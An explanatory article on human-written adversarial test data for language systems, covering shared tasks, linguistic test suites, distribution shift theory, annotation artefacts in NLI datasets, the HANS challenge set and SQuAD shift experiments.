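# Human-written adversarial test data for language systems, and their brittleness under distribution shift

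## What human-written adversarial test data is

Human-written adversarial test data consists of inputs that people write to make a language system give the wrong answer, while other people still agree on the right one. For example, a writer might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" Both sentences are praise, but a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may well label the first correctly and the second wrongly.

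The simplest such programs treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, or of short word sequences called n-grams. In training, the program gives each word a weight based on the reviews in which it occurred. To classify a sentence, it adds up the weights. "Love" raises the total, making a positive classification more likely. "Mad" occurs mostly in the writing of annoyed people, so it lowers the total, and "for", "this" and "movie" contribute too little to offset it. A program that also counts pairs of words could give "mad for" its own positive weight, but only if the pair occurred often enough in the training reviews.

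The example comes from *Build It, Break It*, the instruction page of a 2017 shared task (a research competition in which all teams work on the same problem). *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, the account of the event by its organisers, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), repeats the example as a failure to be expected, but does not report how any system answered it. The instructions also include an example that is less likely to fool a system. Changing "Every actor in this movie is horrible" to "Every actor in this movie is wonderful" reverses the opinion, but the organisers expected even a crude system to label the new sentence correctly, because the one changed word is enough to identify the opinion. In both cases the original and rewritten sentences form a minimal pair, meaning two inputs that differ by one small, identifiable change, which may or may not change the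 correct label.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

Developers of a system like the review sorter begin with a collection of examples, each an input with its correct answer, or label. They fit the program's parameters to one part, the training set. They compare versions and settings on a second part, the development set, and reserve a third, the test set, for the final score.

Many language systems are now trained in two stages. In pretraining, a general-purpose model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of generalisation testing in natural language processing (NLP), researchers typically score a fine-tuned model on a random split of the task data. The labelled examples for fine-tuning and testing therefore still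 come from the same pool, however large the pretraining stage is.

Examples drawn separately from one and the same distribution are independent and identically distributed, or iid. The distribution here is the probability of meeting each possible input x together with each possible label y, and it factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor measures how common an input is. The second determines which label goes with it, and in that sense describes the task. In an iid test, both factors are the same as in training. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, treats this as the default assumption of machine learning. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a system was trained on and the one it is tested or used on. A system is brittle if it scores well on iid test data but fails on inputs that people handle easily.

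Under covariate shift, only the input distribution p(x) changes. The textbook's example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons, which look different but have the same correct labels. "I'm mad for this movie!" is another example. Its writer made an uncommon way of praising a film more common in the test data than in the training data, but the correct label for the sentence hasn't changed.

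Label shift is a change in how frequent the labels are, p(y), while the kinds of inputs that go with each label stay the same. The textbook's example is medical diagnosis, where the prevalence of diseases changes but their symptoms don't. A cough that most likely meant a cold in summer may most likely mean influenza during an epidemic. In a film-review test, label shift would mean a different proportion of hostile reviews, written in the same way as before. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* instead uses "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), where the same input takes a different label. Its example is "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The textbook calls this concept shift, which is less confusing.

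People who write test data can introduce concept shift by accident. Suppose a writer labels a lukewarm sentence as positive when most readers would call it negative. The test now contradicts the training data about what the task is, and the survey points out that it is then unclear which decision would count as good generalisation. This is why the second half of the definition of a human-written adversarial example requires other people to agree with the label. Without their agreement, the mistake may be the writer's rather than the model's.

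The standard statistical correction for covariate shift multiplies the penalty for an error on each training example by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the input in the test data and q(x) is its probability in the training data. Inputs that are common in the test data then count for more in training. This does not fully solve the problem, because it requires every test input to have had some chance of occurring in training. If q(x) is zero and p(x) is not, the ratio is infinite. For example, if no training review used "mad for" as praise, developers have no example of that use to give extra weight to.

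### The tasks

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. In the form used above, the input is one sentence from a film review and the label is positive or negative.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text entails a second sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. "A woman is playing the violin on stage" entails "A woman is making music" and contradicts "The stage is empty". It neither entails nor contradicts "The audience is enjoying the concert".

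In extractive question answering, the system receives a passage and a question, and answers by selecting a span of the passage. This makes scoring simple, because a program can compare the selected words with the words that people marked as the answer. Researchers also call the task reading comprehension.

In fact verification, a system is given a claim and a body of reference text. It has to find the relevant passages and decide whether they support the claim, refute it, or do neither. An adversarial writer can therefore try to write claims that cause errors in the search, the judgement, or both.

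### Neighbouring kinds of test

The word "adversarial" also covers inputs that a program produces by altering existing ones. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* places human-written and automatically generated adversarial data in one class, because both involve pairing a constructed test set with a natural corpus. A program that swaps neighbouring letters, turning "movie" into "moive", can make thousands of variants in seconds, and nobody needs to relabel them, since a typing error does not change whether a review is positive or negative. But such a program makes only the kinds of changes whose effect on the answer its author worked out beforehand. By contrast, the writer of "I'm mad for this movie!" drew on knowledge of an idiom, and could just as easily have changed the meaning and supplied a new label.

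Letter swaps also test for one particular fault, an answer that changes when the meaning has not. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) reports the opposite fault in question-answering models that seemed successful by the usual measures. They tended to keep the same answer when a change to the text altered its meaning. Human and automatic writing can overlap. One team in the 2017 task had a program choose the words to replace, and people then checked the grammar and the labels.

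Fixed test suites are also written by people, but their writers work from a list of linguistic phenomena rather than from a system's behaviour. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) distinguishes these suites from adversarial testing. An ordinary benchmark inherits the frequencies of the dataset it was sampled from, while a test suite covers a range of item types regardless of their frequency. Adversarial testing explores the limits of one system's competence by looking for minimal pairs in which the system gets one member right and the other wrong. A test suite item is worth keeping even if every system passes it, because it documents that the systems can handle the phenomenon, whereas an adversarial example serves its purpose only if it defeats a system.

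Difficulty is not enough either. A language model may fail a question that most educated people would also fail. Such a failure is worth measuring, but it shows a limit of knowledge or skill rather than brittleness. The film example is telling because it is easy for a person. Expert-written tests of recent models blur this distinction, since their writers keep questions that several leading models miss and few non-specialists could answer.

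### From test suites to breakers

Linguists were writing sentences to test programs well before the field settled on standard datasets. In an early collection from Hewlett-Packard, *HP - NL Test Suite*, Flickinger, Friedman and colleagues (1987) arranged short sentences about an imaginary office under grammatical headings. "Abrams hired Browne" illustrates a verb with two obligatory arguments. The section on pronoun case includes "She hired him" and, a few lines later, "She hired he", marked with an asterisk as ungrammatical. The headings are marked "core" or "periphery" to indicate roughly how central each phenomenon is. A year later, the report of the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1988) noted that the field had reached little agreement about training sets and test sets.

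A larger European project, Test Suites for Natural Language Processing, ran from December 1993 to March 1996. In *TSNLP*, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues describe about 5,000 test items in each of English, French and German, compared with 3,000 in the English-only Hewlett-Packard suite. They wrote that corpora have the advantage of reflecting naturally occurring data, while test suites offer systematic coverage, control over the data, exhaustiveness and negative examples. The project created its negative examples by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words in well-formed sentences, for example by changing "He saw the boy" to "He the boy saw". About two thirds of the English items were ungrammatical.

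When the French company Aerospatiale ran the suite on a commercial French grammar checker, the checker did well on agreement but badly on complementation (which objects or clauses a word requires). It also accepted many ill-formed sentences and failed to analyse 19% of the items fully. A single accuracy figure on newspaper text would not have shown where the checker was weak.

Most writers of these suites started from features of the language, but some started from guesses about how a system worked. Balkan (1994), in *Test Suites*, describes suites whose writers try to "second guess" the rules of a system they cannot inspect. Her example is a suite for grammar checkers by S. Douglas from 1990. Suppose a checker compares each verb only with the noun phrase just before it. Given "John and Mary are", it will pair "Mary" with "are" and flag a correct sentence as an error. The writer has guessed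 at a simple mechanism and found an input that is trivial for people but on which that mechanism must fail. "I'm mad for this movie!" is constructed the same way, but its target is a classifier that counts words. Balkan also notes that a suite is of little use for predicting how a system will perform on a user's documents unless its items are weighted by how often each phenomenon occurs in real text.

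Test suites then went out of fashion. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, describes a hiatus of a couple of decades before they returned as challenge sets. It also notes that most benchmark datasets come from text corpora and so reflect how often linguistic phenomena naturally occur. The hiatus was not complete, since Ettinger and colleagues cite test sets from 2009, 2011 and 2014 aimed at particular phenomena in parsing and entailment.

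*Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (Smith, 2012) explicitly proposed the use of adversaries, partly because long reuse of one annotated test set might lead a whole research community to overfit to its peculiarities. Smith described a game between two players, "Zellig", named after the linguist Zellig Harris, and "Claude", named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Zellig takes a real sentence and makes a false one from it. Claude receives the two in random order and must pick out the false one. No Claude can do better than 50% if Zellig merely copies the real sentence, while every Claude should do very well if Zellig strings letters together at random. Smith concluded that the quality of a Zellig depends on the Claudes it faces, and that a good Zellig fools the Claudes of its day, but some more than others.

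Zellig could be a program, such as one that searches for the most probable string within a small distance of the original, or a linguist who corrupts the sentence by hand to test a theory. The 2017 task also paired a real sentence with an altered one, but the altered sentence was supposed to be good English, and the system had to do its ordinary job on it rather than detect a forgery. In 2015, between the two tasks, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost published "Beat the machine", an article on challenging people to find the "unknown unknowns" of a predictive model. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) cites it.

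The immediate prompt for the task was a remark at a workshop on representation learning during the 2016 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to *Build It, Break It*, the researcher Chris Dyer said he could construct an example on which any given linguistically naive model would fail, and most of the panel agreed. The task page calls Dyer the moderator, but Ettinger and colleagues thank him as a panelist and report that some panelists thought they could probably break any NLP system with very little effort. The organisers were struck by how lightly the experts conceded the point. They borrowed the format of the Build It Break It Fix It Contest from software security and invited some teams to build language systems and others to break them.

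## Why training and testing on the same distribution misses rare phenomena

The organisers of the 2017 task blamed the way NLP researchers usually train and evaluate their systems for the brittleness that the panelists had conceded. Ettinger and colleagues write that the field adopted the probably approximately correct (PAC) model from machine learning, a mathematical account of learning that goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. In that model, a learner receives examples drawn independently from the same distribution (iid examples) and succeeds if it very probably finds a rule with a low error rate on further examples from that distribution. Researchers typically add a uniform cost function, which counts every error equally.

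Training adjusts a system to reduce its average loss, the penalty for wrong answers averaged over all the training examples. Ettinger and colleagues argue that a rare phenomenon adds little to this average, so the system gains little by learning to handle it. The test set comes from the same source, so it also contains few examples of the phenomenon, and failing on them barely lowers the score. The development set has few examples too, so developers who read through their system's mistakes are unlikely to notice the failure. But users will eventually encounter the phenomenon, and some will look for it, because any released system attracts people who want to break it for fun. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of negation. A system can ignore words like "not" because they are relatively infrequent and usually have only a small effect on the loss.

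### Error as a sum over phenomena

Suppose that every input belongs to exactly one phenomenon k, where a sentence that combines several counts as a phenomenon of its own. Let f_k be the share of inputs that belong to phenomenon k, and e_k the system's error rate on them. The total error rate is then

E = Σ f_k · e_k

If the frequencies change from f_k to g_k and the error rates stay the same, the total changes by

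E′ − E = Σ (g_k − f_k) · e_k

The score drops whenever the new distribution gives more weight to phenomena that the system handles badly, even though the system hasn't changed. Someone who can choose the frequencies freely can put all the weight on the worst phenomenon, which raises the error rate from the average of the e_k to the largest. This is a simple case of covariate shift, because it assumes that the examples of each phenomenon are as hard as before. A breaker who picks out the most confusing negated sentences raises both e_k and g_k for negation.

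If a phenomenon occurs in 0.2% of sentences, a test set of 500 sentences, the size of the development set that the 2017 organisers collected for sentiment analysis, will contain one example on average. The probability that it contains none is 0.998^500, or about 37%. A system that always fails on the phenomenon loses 0.2 points of accuracy compared with one that never does. But if accuracy is around 90%, the standard error of a score on 500 sentences is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 points, so nobody could detect the loss. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.2 points would take almost 90,000 test sentences. If the phenomenon instead made up half of the inputs, a system that always fails on it and is 90% accurate on everything else would score 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0% = 45%.

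Many rare failures together lower an iid score. Suppose a system always fails on fifty phenomena, each occurring in 0.2% of sentences, and makes no other mistakes. It scores 90%, the same as a system that errs on a random tenth of all inputs. The score accurately measures how often each system is wrong, but it doesn't show that a person who discovers one of the fifty phenomena can make the first system fail every time. A tester would need about 50,000 random sentences to get 100 examples of one such phenomenon, while a person who suspects the weakness can write them directly.

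### Whether rare errors deserve more weight

A developer might reply that rare inputs deserve the small weight they get in an iid score. Fixing a complete failure on 0.2% of inputs prevents two mistakes per thousand inputs, while reducing the error rate on the other inputs from 10% to 9% prevents about ten. Some rare errors also result from useful default assumptions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that language understanding depends on such assumptions because speakers leave most of the context unstated. A system asked who is president of the United States should name the current one, although that answer is wrong in a conversation about the television series *The West Wing*.

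This reply is sound if the system will meet the same mix of inputs in use as in the test, and if all errors are about equally harmful. If some errors do more harm than others, the quantity to minimise is Σ f_k · c_k · e_k, where f_k is the frequency of phenomenon k, c_k is the harm done by an error on it, and e_k is the system's error rate on it. A program that overlooks "no" in "no sign of a tumour" could do far more harm than a film-review sorter that miscounts one opinion by overlooking "not", and negation might then deserve attention even if it were rare. Developers also can't control the mix of inputs once hostile users are involved, because those users can repeat a successful attack as often as they like.

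### Whether training neglects rare phenomena

The 2017 sentiment training set had 6,921 sentences, so a phenomenon that appears in 0.2% of sentences would occur in about 14 of them. A large neural network can fit all 14 without doing worse on the rest, so their small share of the average loss doesn't force it to ignore them. The greater difficulty is that many different rules fit the same 14 examples.

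*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes one way a system can fit its training data perfectly and still learn the wrong rule. Language has so many possible inputs that a random sample will rarely contain two that differ in a single word. The sample therefore doesn't show which one-word changes reverse the label, and a learner biased toward simple rules may learn a rule under which few such changes reverse it. Minimal pairs show which changes do.

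*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) provides direct evidence of this problem for negation. It examined eight popular datasets covering six tasks and found fewer negations than in general-purpose English. A reader could often ignore the negations that did occur and still give the right answer. Transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) trained on these datasets did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially where the negation mattered. This is close to what Ettinger and colleagues had described, except that negation is not especially rare in English and became rare in the datasets because of how people built them. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) was still working on the problem three years later.

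### Learning under shift requires assumptions

One might hope for a learning algorithm that copes with any shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that there is none, at least for a learner that has labelled examples only from the training distribution. Their learner also receives unlabelled examples from the target distribution, the one on which it will be judged. They asked which of three assumptions would guarantee success:

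- Covariate shift holds, so the same input has the same label in both distributions.
- The two distributions of inputs are close, by a measure that considers only differences relevant to the learner's class of rules.
- Some single rule in that class has a low error rate on both distributions.

Their simplest counterexample places evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1, alternating between the training and target distributions. Every training point is labeled 0 and every target point is labeled 1. No point belongs to both distributions, so covariate shift holds trivially, and if the spacing is small, the two distributions are very close. The learner chooses a threshold and labels everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. One threshold is perfect for the training points and another is perfect for the target points, but the best threshold for the training points gets nearly every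 target point wrong.

A cleverer algorithm would not help. If two possible labellings agree on all the training points and disagree on all the target points, the algorithm receives the same data in both cases and must give the same answers. Its two error rates on the target add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, whatever the size of the samples. Ben-David and colleagues proved a similar result for cases where covariate shift holds and a good joint rule exists, but the two distributions are far apart. Earlier work had shown that a good joint rule does guarantee success when the distributions are close, with or without covariate shift.

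The theorem is about the worst case, but English is not a set of arbitrarily labelled points. A reader who has never met "mad for" may guess its meaning from "crazy about", but the guess relies on a relation between the two expressions, and the theorem shows that some such relation is necessary. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* that few NLP papers on robustness state their assumptions. Most implicitly assume that each input has one right answer and that covariate shift holds, but these assumptions are not enough to support a claim that a system will handle what it has not seen.

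More unlabelled text is only a partial remedy. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most can be unlabelled examples from the target. The impossibility results no longer apply when labelled target examples are available. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how to combine a small number of labelled target examples with a large training set from a different distribution. Sentences that breakers write and label are labelled target examples, though the target is a distribution that the breakers created.

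### The comparison with children

Ettinger and colleagues contrast the systems' brittleness with very young children's ability to make subtle distinctions that have little support in the language they have heard, citing Crain and Nakayama (1987) and Legate and Yang (2002). The classic case is how English speakers form questions. For a short sentence such as "The dog is hungry", moving the first "is" to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's "is". The two rules give different results for "The dog that is sleeping is hungry". Moving the main clause's "is" gives the correct question, "Is the dog that is sleeping hungry?", but a child who had learned to move the first "is" would say "Is the dog that sleeping is hungry?"

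Some linguists argue that children must start with some knowledge of grammar because they hardly ever hear the sentences that would rule out the wrong rule. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Critics reply that these sentences are more common than its supporters claim, or that children can work out the right rule from other evidence. Legate and Yang's "Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments" is part of this dispute, so citing it doesn't settle the matter.

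The case against iid testing does not depend on whether children are born with grammatical knowledge. If they are, that knowledge is the kind of assumption the impossibility theorem requires, and if they aren't, their experience must be richer than it looks. Either way, adults agree on the label of "I'm mad for this movie!", and that agreement is enough to test a system for brittleness. The question matters more for repairing systems, because it affects whether to look for better built-in assumptions or for more data.

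### What pretraining changes

Pretraining exposes a system to far more text than any task dataset does. A phenomenon that occurs once in a million sentences will occur about a thousand times in a billion, so a model's web pretraining text probably contains many uses of "mad for" as praise. The frequencies in the film-review data therefore no longer indicate what the model has had a chance to learn.

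Some results fit this objection. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a large NLI dataset, and tested them on HANS, a challenge set of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. When the second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT-base was right 12.9% of the time and RoBERTa-large 56.2%. RoBERTa's pretraining corpus is larger and more varied than BERT's, and Kaushik and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that this might explain its better results outside the training domain. But RoBERTa-large is also bigger than BERT-base, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the corpus. Both models date from before 2020, and their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would do.

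Pretraining does not solve the measurement problem, because a random sample of film-review sentences will still contain few examples of a rare phenomenon, however much text a model has read. Test results are also harder to interpret when nobody knows exactly what the training distribution was, or whether it included the test questions. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) calls the usual practice "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" evaluation, and argues that it favours models that can absorb unlimited data and pick up arbitrary statistical patterns in the fine-tuning set. The paper grants that such models are valuable in applications, but proposes a parallel set of evaluations, with a leaderboard if necessary, that would reward models for generalising as people do.

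### Competency problems

Rare phenomena often consist of common words in an unusual combination. "Amazing" is common in film reviews and "amazing" in a complaint is not, so a system can do well by treating the word as praise wherever it occurs. Gardner and colleagues argue that a test of language understanding should remove this advantage completely. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, provides any information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every feature x_i

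p(y | x_i) = 0.5

Only the combination of features then determines the answer. They don't claim that real reviews look like this, and they accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately. They object to treating the resulting score as evidence of understanding.

They also explain why people who create datasets will not produce balanced data by accident. In their model, a person draws examples from a balanced distribution and, whenever a certain word appears with a negative label, discards the example with probability r. Among the examples that contain the word, the positive share becomes 1/(2 − r). If the person discards one in five, the share is 1/1.8, or about 56%, and it stays there however many examples the person collects. The imbalance does become easier to detect. The test statistic is

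z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p̂ is the observed positive share and n the number of examples that contain the word. With a share of 56%, z is about 1 for 100 examples, which could easily be chance, and about 11 for 10,000, which could not.

Gardner and colleagues applied a three-label version of this test to SNLI, a large NLI dataset for which crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair. A great many words were associated with one label, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". To find out whether models learn these associations, the researchers gave single words as input to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the average probability the model gave that label on the 50 words most strongly associated with it and on the 50 least associated. The averages differed by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.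 They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reveal how a model treats the words in context.

Their analysis also shows that, under strong assumptions of independence, editing existing examples to make minimal pairs removes the associations if the edits reverse the label about half the time. In one set of edited yes/no questions, the median reversal rate for a word was 43%, and most of the associations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, the edits always reversed the label, and the associations stayed about as strong as before.

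The definition drew objections within a year. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a small grammar of sentences like "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". For no part of the sentence to predict the sentiment, reviewers would have to like pizza and sushi equally. Exactly half of both the favourable and the unfavourable sentences would also have to contain a negation, so that "delicious" was as common in complaints as in praise. A larger grammar would add more conditions. Associations between words and labels therefore arise even when nobody has introduced a bias, and Eisenstein argues that only some of them are a threat. The sentiment stays the same if "pizza" becomes "movie", but changes if "amazing" becomes "greasy". A system that relies on "pizza" will therefore fail where tastes differ. A statistical test cannot tell the two cases apart, because doing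 so takes knowledge of the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words is not enough. In a training set that labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, each word occurs equally often with both labels. But a system can memorise the four pairs, and will then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well only moves the problem to longer sequences, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would be useful.

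These criticisms apply more to balanced training data than to adversarial writing. A breaker needs only a context in which a word's usual association gives the wrong answer and readers agree on the right one, not a balanced dataset. But Joshi and colleagues show that the context can also cause problems. They point out that a word like "not" is often necessary but not sufficient for the right answer, so a good system should respond to it. To test whether a model relies on such a feature alone, the tester has to keep it fixed and change something else, which may add a second difficulty. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs without entailment, but 93.6% on pairs from MNLI itself that also shared most of their words and lacked entailment. The HANS pairs require understanding passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so the model may have failed on those constructions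 as well as relying too much on shared words.

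## What systems learn instead, and how far scores fall under shift

A system can score well on iid test data without learning the task if it learns a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in one dataset but is not what the task is meant to test. Shortcuts are easy to look for in NLI. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both sentences, so a program that reads only one should do little better than guess.

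### Guessing the label from one sentence

For SNLI, crowdworkers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote one sentence (a hypothesis) for each of the three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

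The clues came from the way people write when they have to produce many sentences quickly. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker made the entailed sentence vaguer ("at least three people"), added a purpose to the neutral one ("to help provide for her family") and put "not" in the contradiction. Across the dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" pointed to entailment, "sad" and "favorite" to neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" to contradiction. "Cat" was probably a clue because so many photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example of an entailed sentence for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. Most were weak individually, so the classifier had to combine many of them. None of the five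 words most typical of SNLI contradictions occurred in more than 3.2% of those contradictions.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network to predict labels from the hypotheses alone on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and no better on the other four. The largest relative gain was on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. Labels were also predictable from hypotheses that people had not written. On a dataset that a program had converted from linguistic annotations, the network scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published result with them was 80.6%.

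These results show that shortcuts were available, but they don't show whether full NLI models used them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But fastText gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that relied only on the same clues would score close to zero there. The model that scored 72.7% must have been using the premise much of the time. Some hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

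Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem, because if every contradiction containing "no" disappears, the word becomes a clue to the other two labels. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could again predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on another's than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share similar patterns. Having people write examples against a live model seems to help somewhat. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports fewer artefacts in NLI examples collected that way.

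### HANS and word overlap

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot reveal shortcuts that use both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise. This rule gives the right label when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". They also tested two narrower versions of the rule.

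| The premise is assumed to entail | A pair for which this is wrong | MNLI pairs supporting / contradicting the rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
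| Any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

The MNLI counts are for the training set, and each row includes the rows below it. The 261 contradicting pairs are weaker evidence against the rule than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those pairs with a separate rule about negation. All 261 make up less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs.

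McCoy and colleagues generated their test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs from each. The rules give the right label for half the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. The nouns could plausibly fill any role in the sentence, so a model could not reject a hypothesis as implausible. When a template depended on which constructions a verb allows, they used only verbs that appeared in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction.

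BERT scored 84% on MNLI and at least 95% on the HANS pairs for which the rules were right. On the others its scores were far below the 50% expected by chance, and three older models never exceeded 11%. BERT was always wrong when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the grammar, because earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. They think MNLI gave it too little evidence that grammar mattered for the label.

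Some of the sentences were hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not using the same rules as the models. The subject-object swaps are clearer examples of brittleness than sentences known to mislead readers, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager".

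Adding 30,000 pairs from the same templates to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to about 100% on every part of HANS, without lowering its MNLI score. To find out whether BERT had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues withheld some of them from training. BERT then scored 93% on one withheld type of non-entailment, in which a relative clause came between the subject and the verb. But its accuracy on passives that entailed the hypothesis fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still included passives that did not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, that passives never entail it.

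### New text without an adversary

McCoy and colleagues chose constructions on which they expected models to fail. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, instead changed only the source of the text. SQuAD is an extractive question answering dataset in which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. The team repeated its procedure, with the same instructions and interface, on unused Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested more than 100 models that other researchers had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. For comparison, members of the team answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 others.

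The table gives the change in F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, compared with the original SQuAD data.

| Source of the new passages | Average over models | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| *New York Times* | −3.8 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| Reddit | −14.0 | −11.5 | −2.9 |
| Amazon | −17.4 | −11.9 | −3.0 |

People and the best model, XLNet, both scored 95.1 on the original data. On the Amazon reviews, people scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. The questions were therefore still answerable, at least by researchers who had practised, so bad questions cannot explain most of XLNet's drop.

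The new Wikipedia questions tested for adaptive overfitting, which Smith had warned about in 2012. Overfitting to SQuAD would have inflated the highest scores most, so scores on the new questions would have levelled off as scores on the old ones rose. Miller and colleagues instead found a nearly linear relationship, in which each extra point on the old test set corresponded to 0.92 points on the new one. XLNet lost 2.7 points, more than the average model, but so did people, who had not been selected for their scores on the old questions. The new questions were probably slightly harder, or their reference answers less consistent.

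SQuAD scores held up on the new Wikipedia set, but an iid test like this can only show that systems handle new questions of the same kind. It does not rule out shortcuts, because repeating a procedure encourages the same habits in writers. For example, a classifier given only the hypotheses would presumably do well on a second SNLI too.

SQuAD scores also remained useful for comparing models on other sources. Each extra point on SQuAD was associated with about 1.36 extra points on the Amazon reviews, so better models generally lost less. XLNet was one exception. It fell from first place to fifth on the Amazon reviews, and its share of exactly correct answers fell by 40 points on the newspaper articles.

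Miller and colleagues could not explain why Reddit and Amazon were so much harder than the newspaper. About a fifth of the questions on these two sources required world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But differences in the reasoning required explained virtually none of the drop in scores, and differences in answer types and sentence structure explained only a little. Training on five more question-answering datasets helped some models but made little difference to many others. On Reddit and Amazon, the best model trained on this extra data, Delphi, beat every model trained only on SQuAD but still scored well below people.

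### Whether pretraining narrowed the gap

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared pretrained transformers with earlier kinds of model. They trained each model on one source of text and tested it on that source and another. For sentiment analysis, for example, they trained models on long amateur film reviews and tested them on short professional ones. The accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, fell from 89.9% to 63.7%, while RoBERTa's fell from 94.3% to 91.0%. For rating how similar two sentences are, they trained models on photo captions and tested them on video captions. The LSTM's correlation with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa's stayed at about 94.

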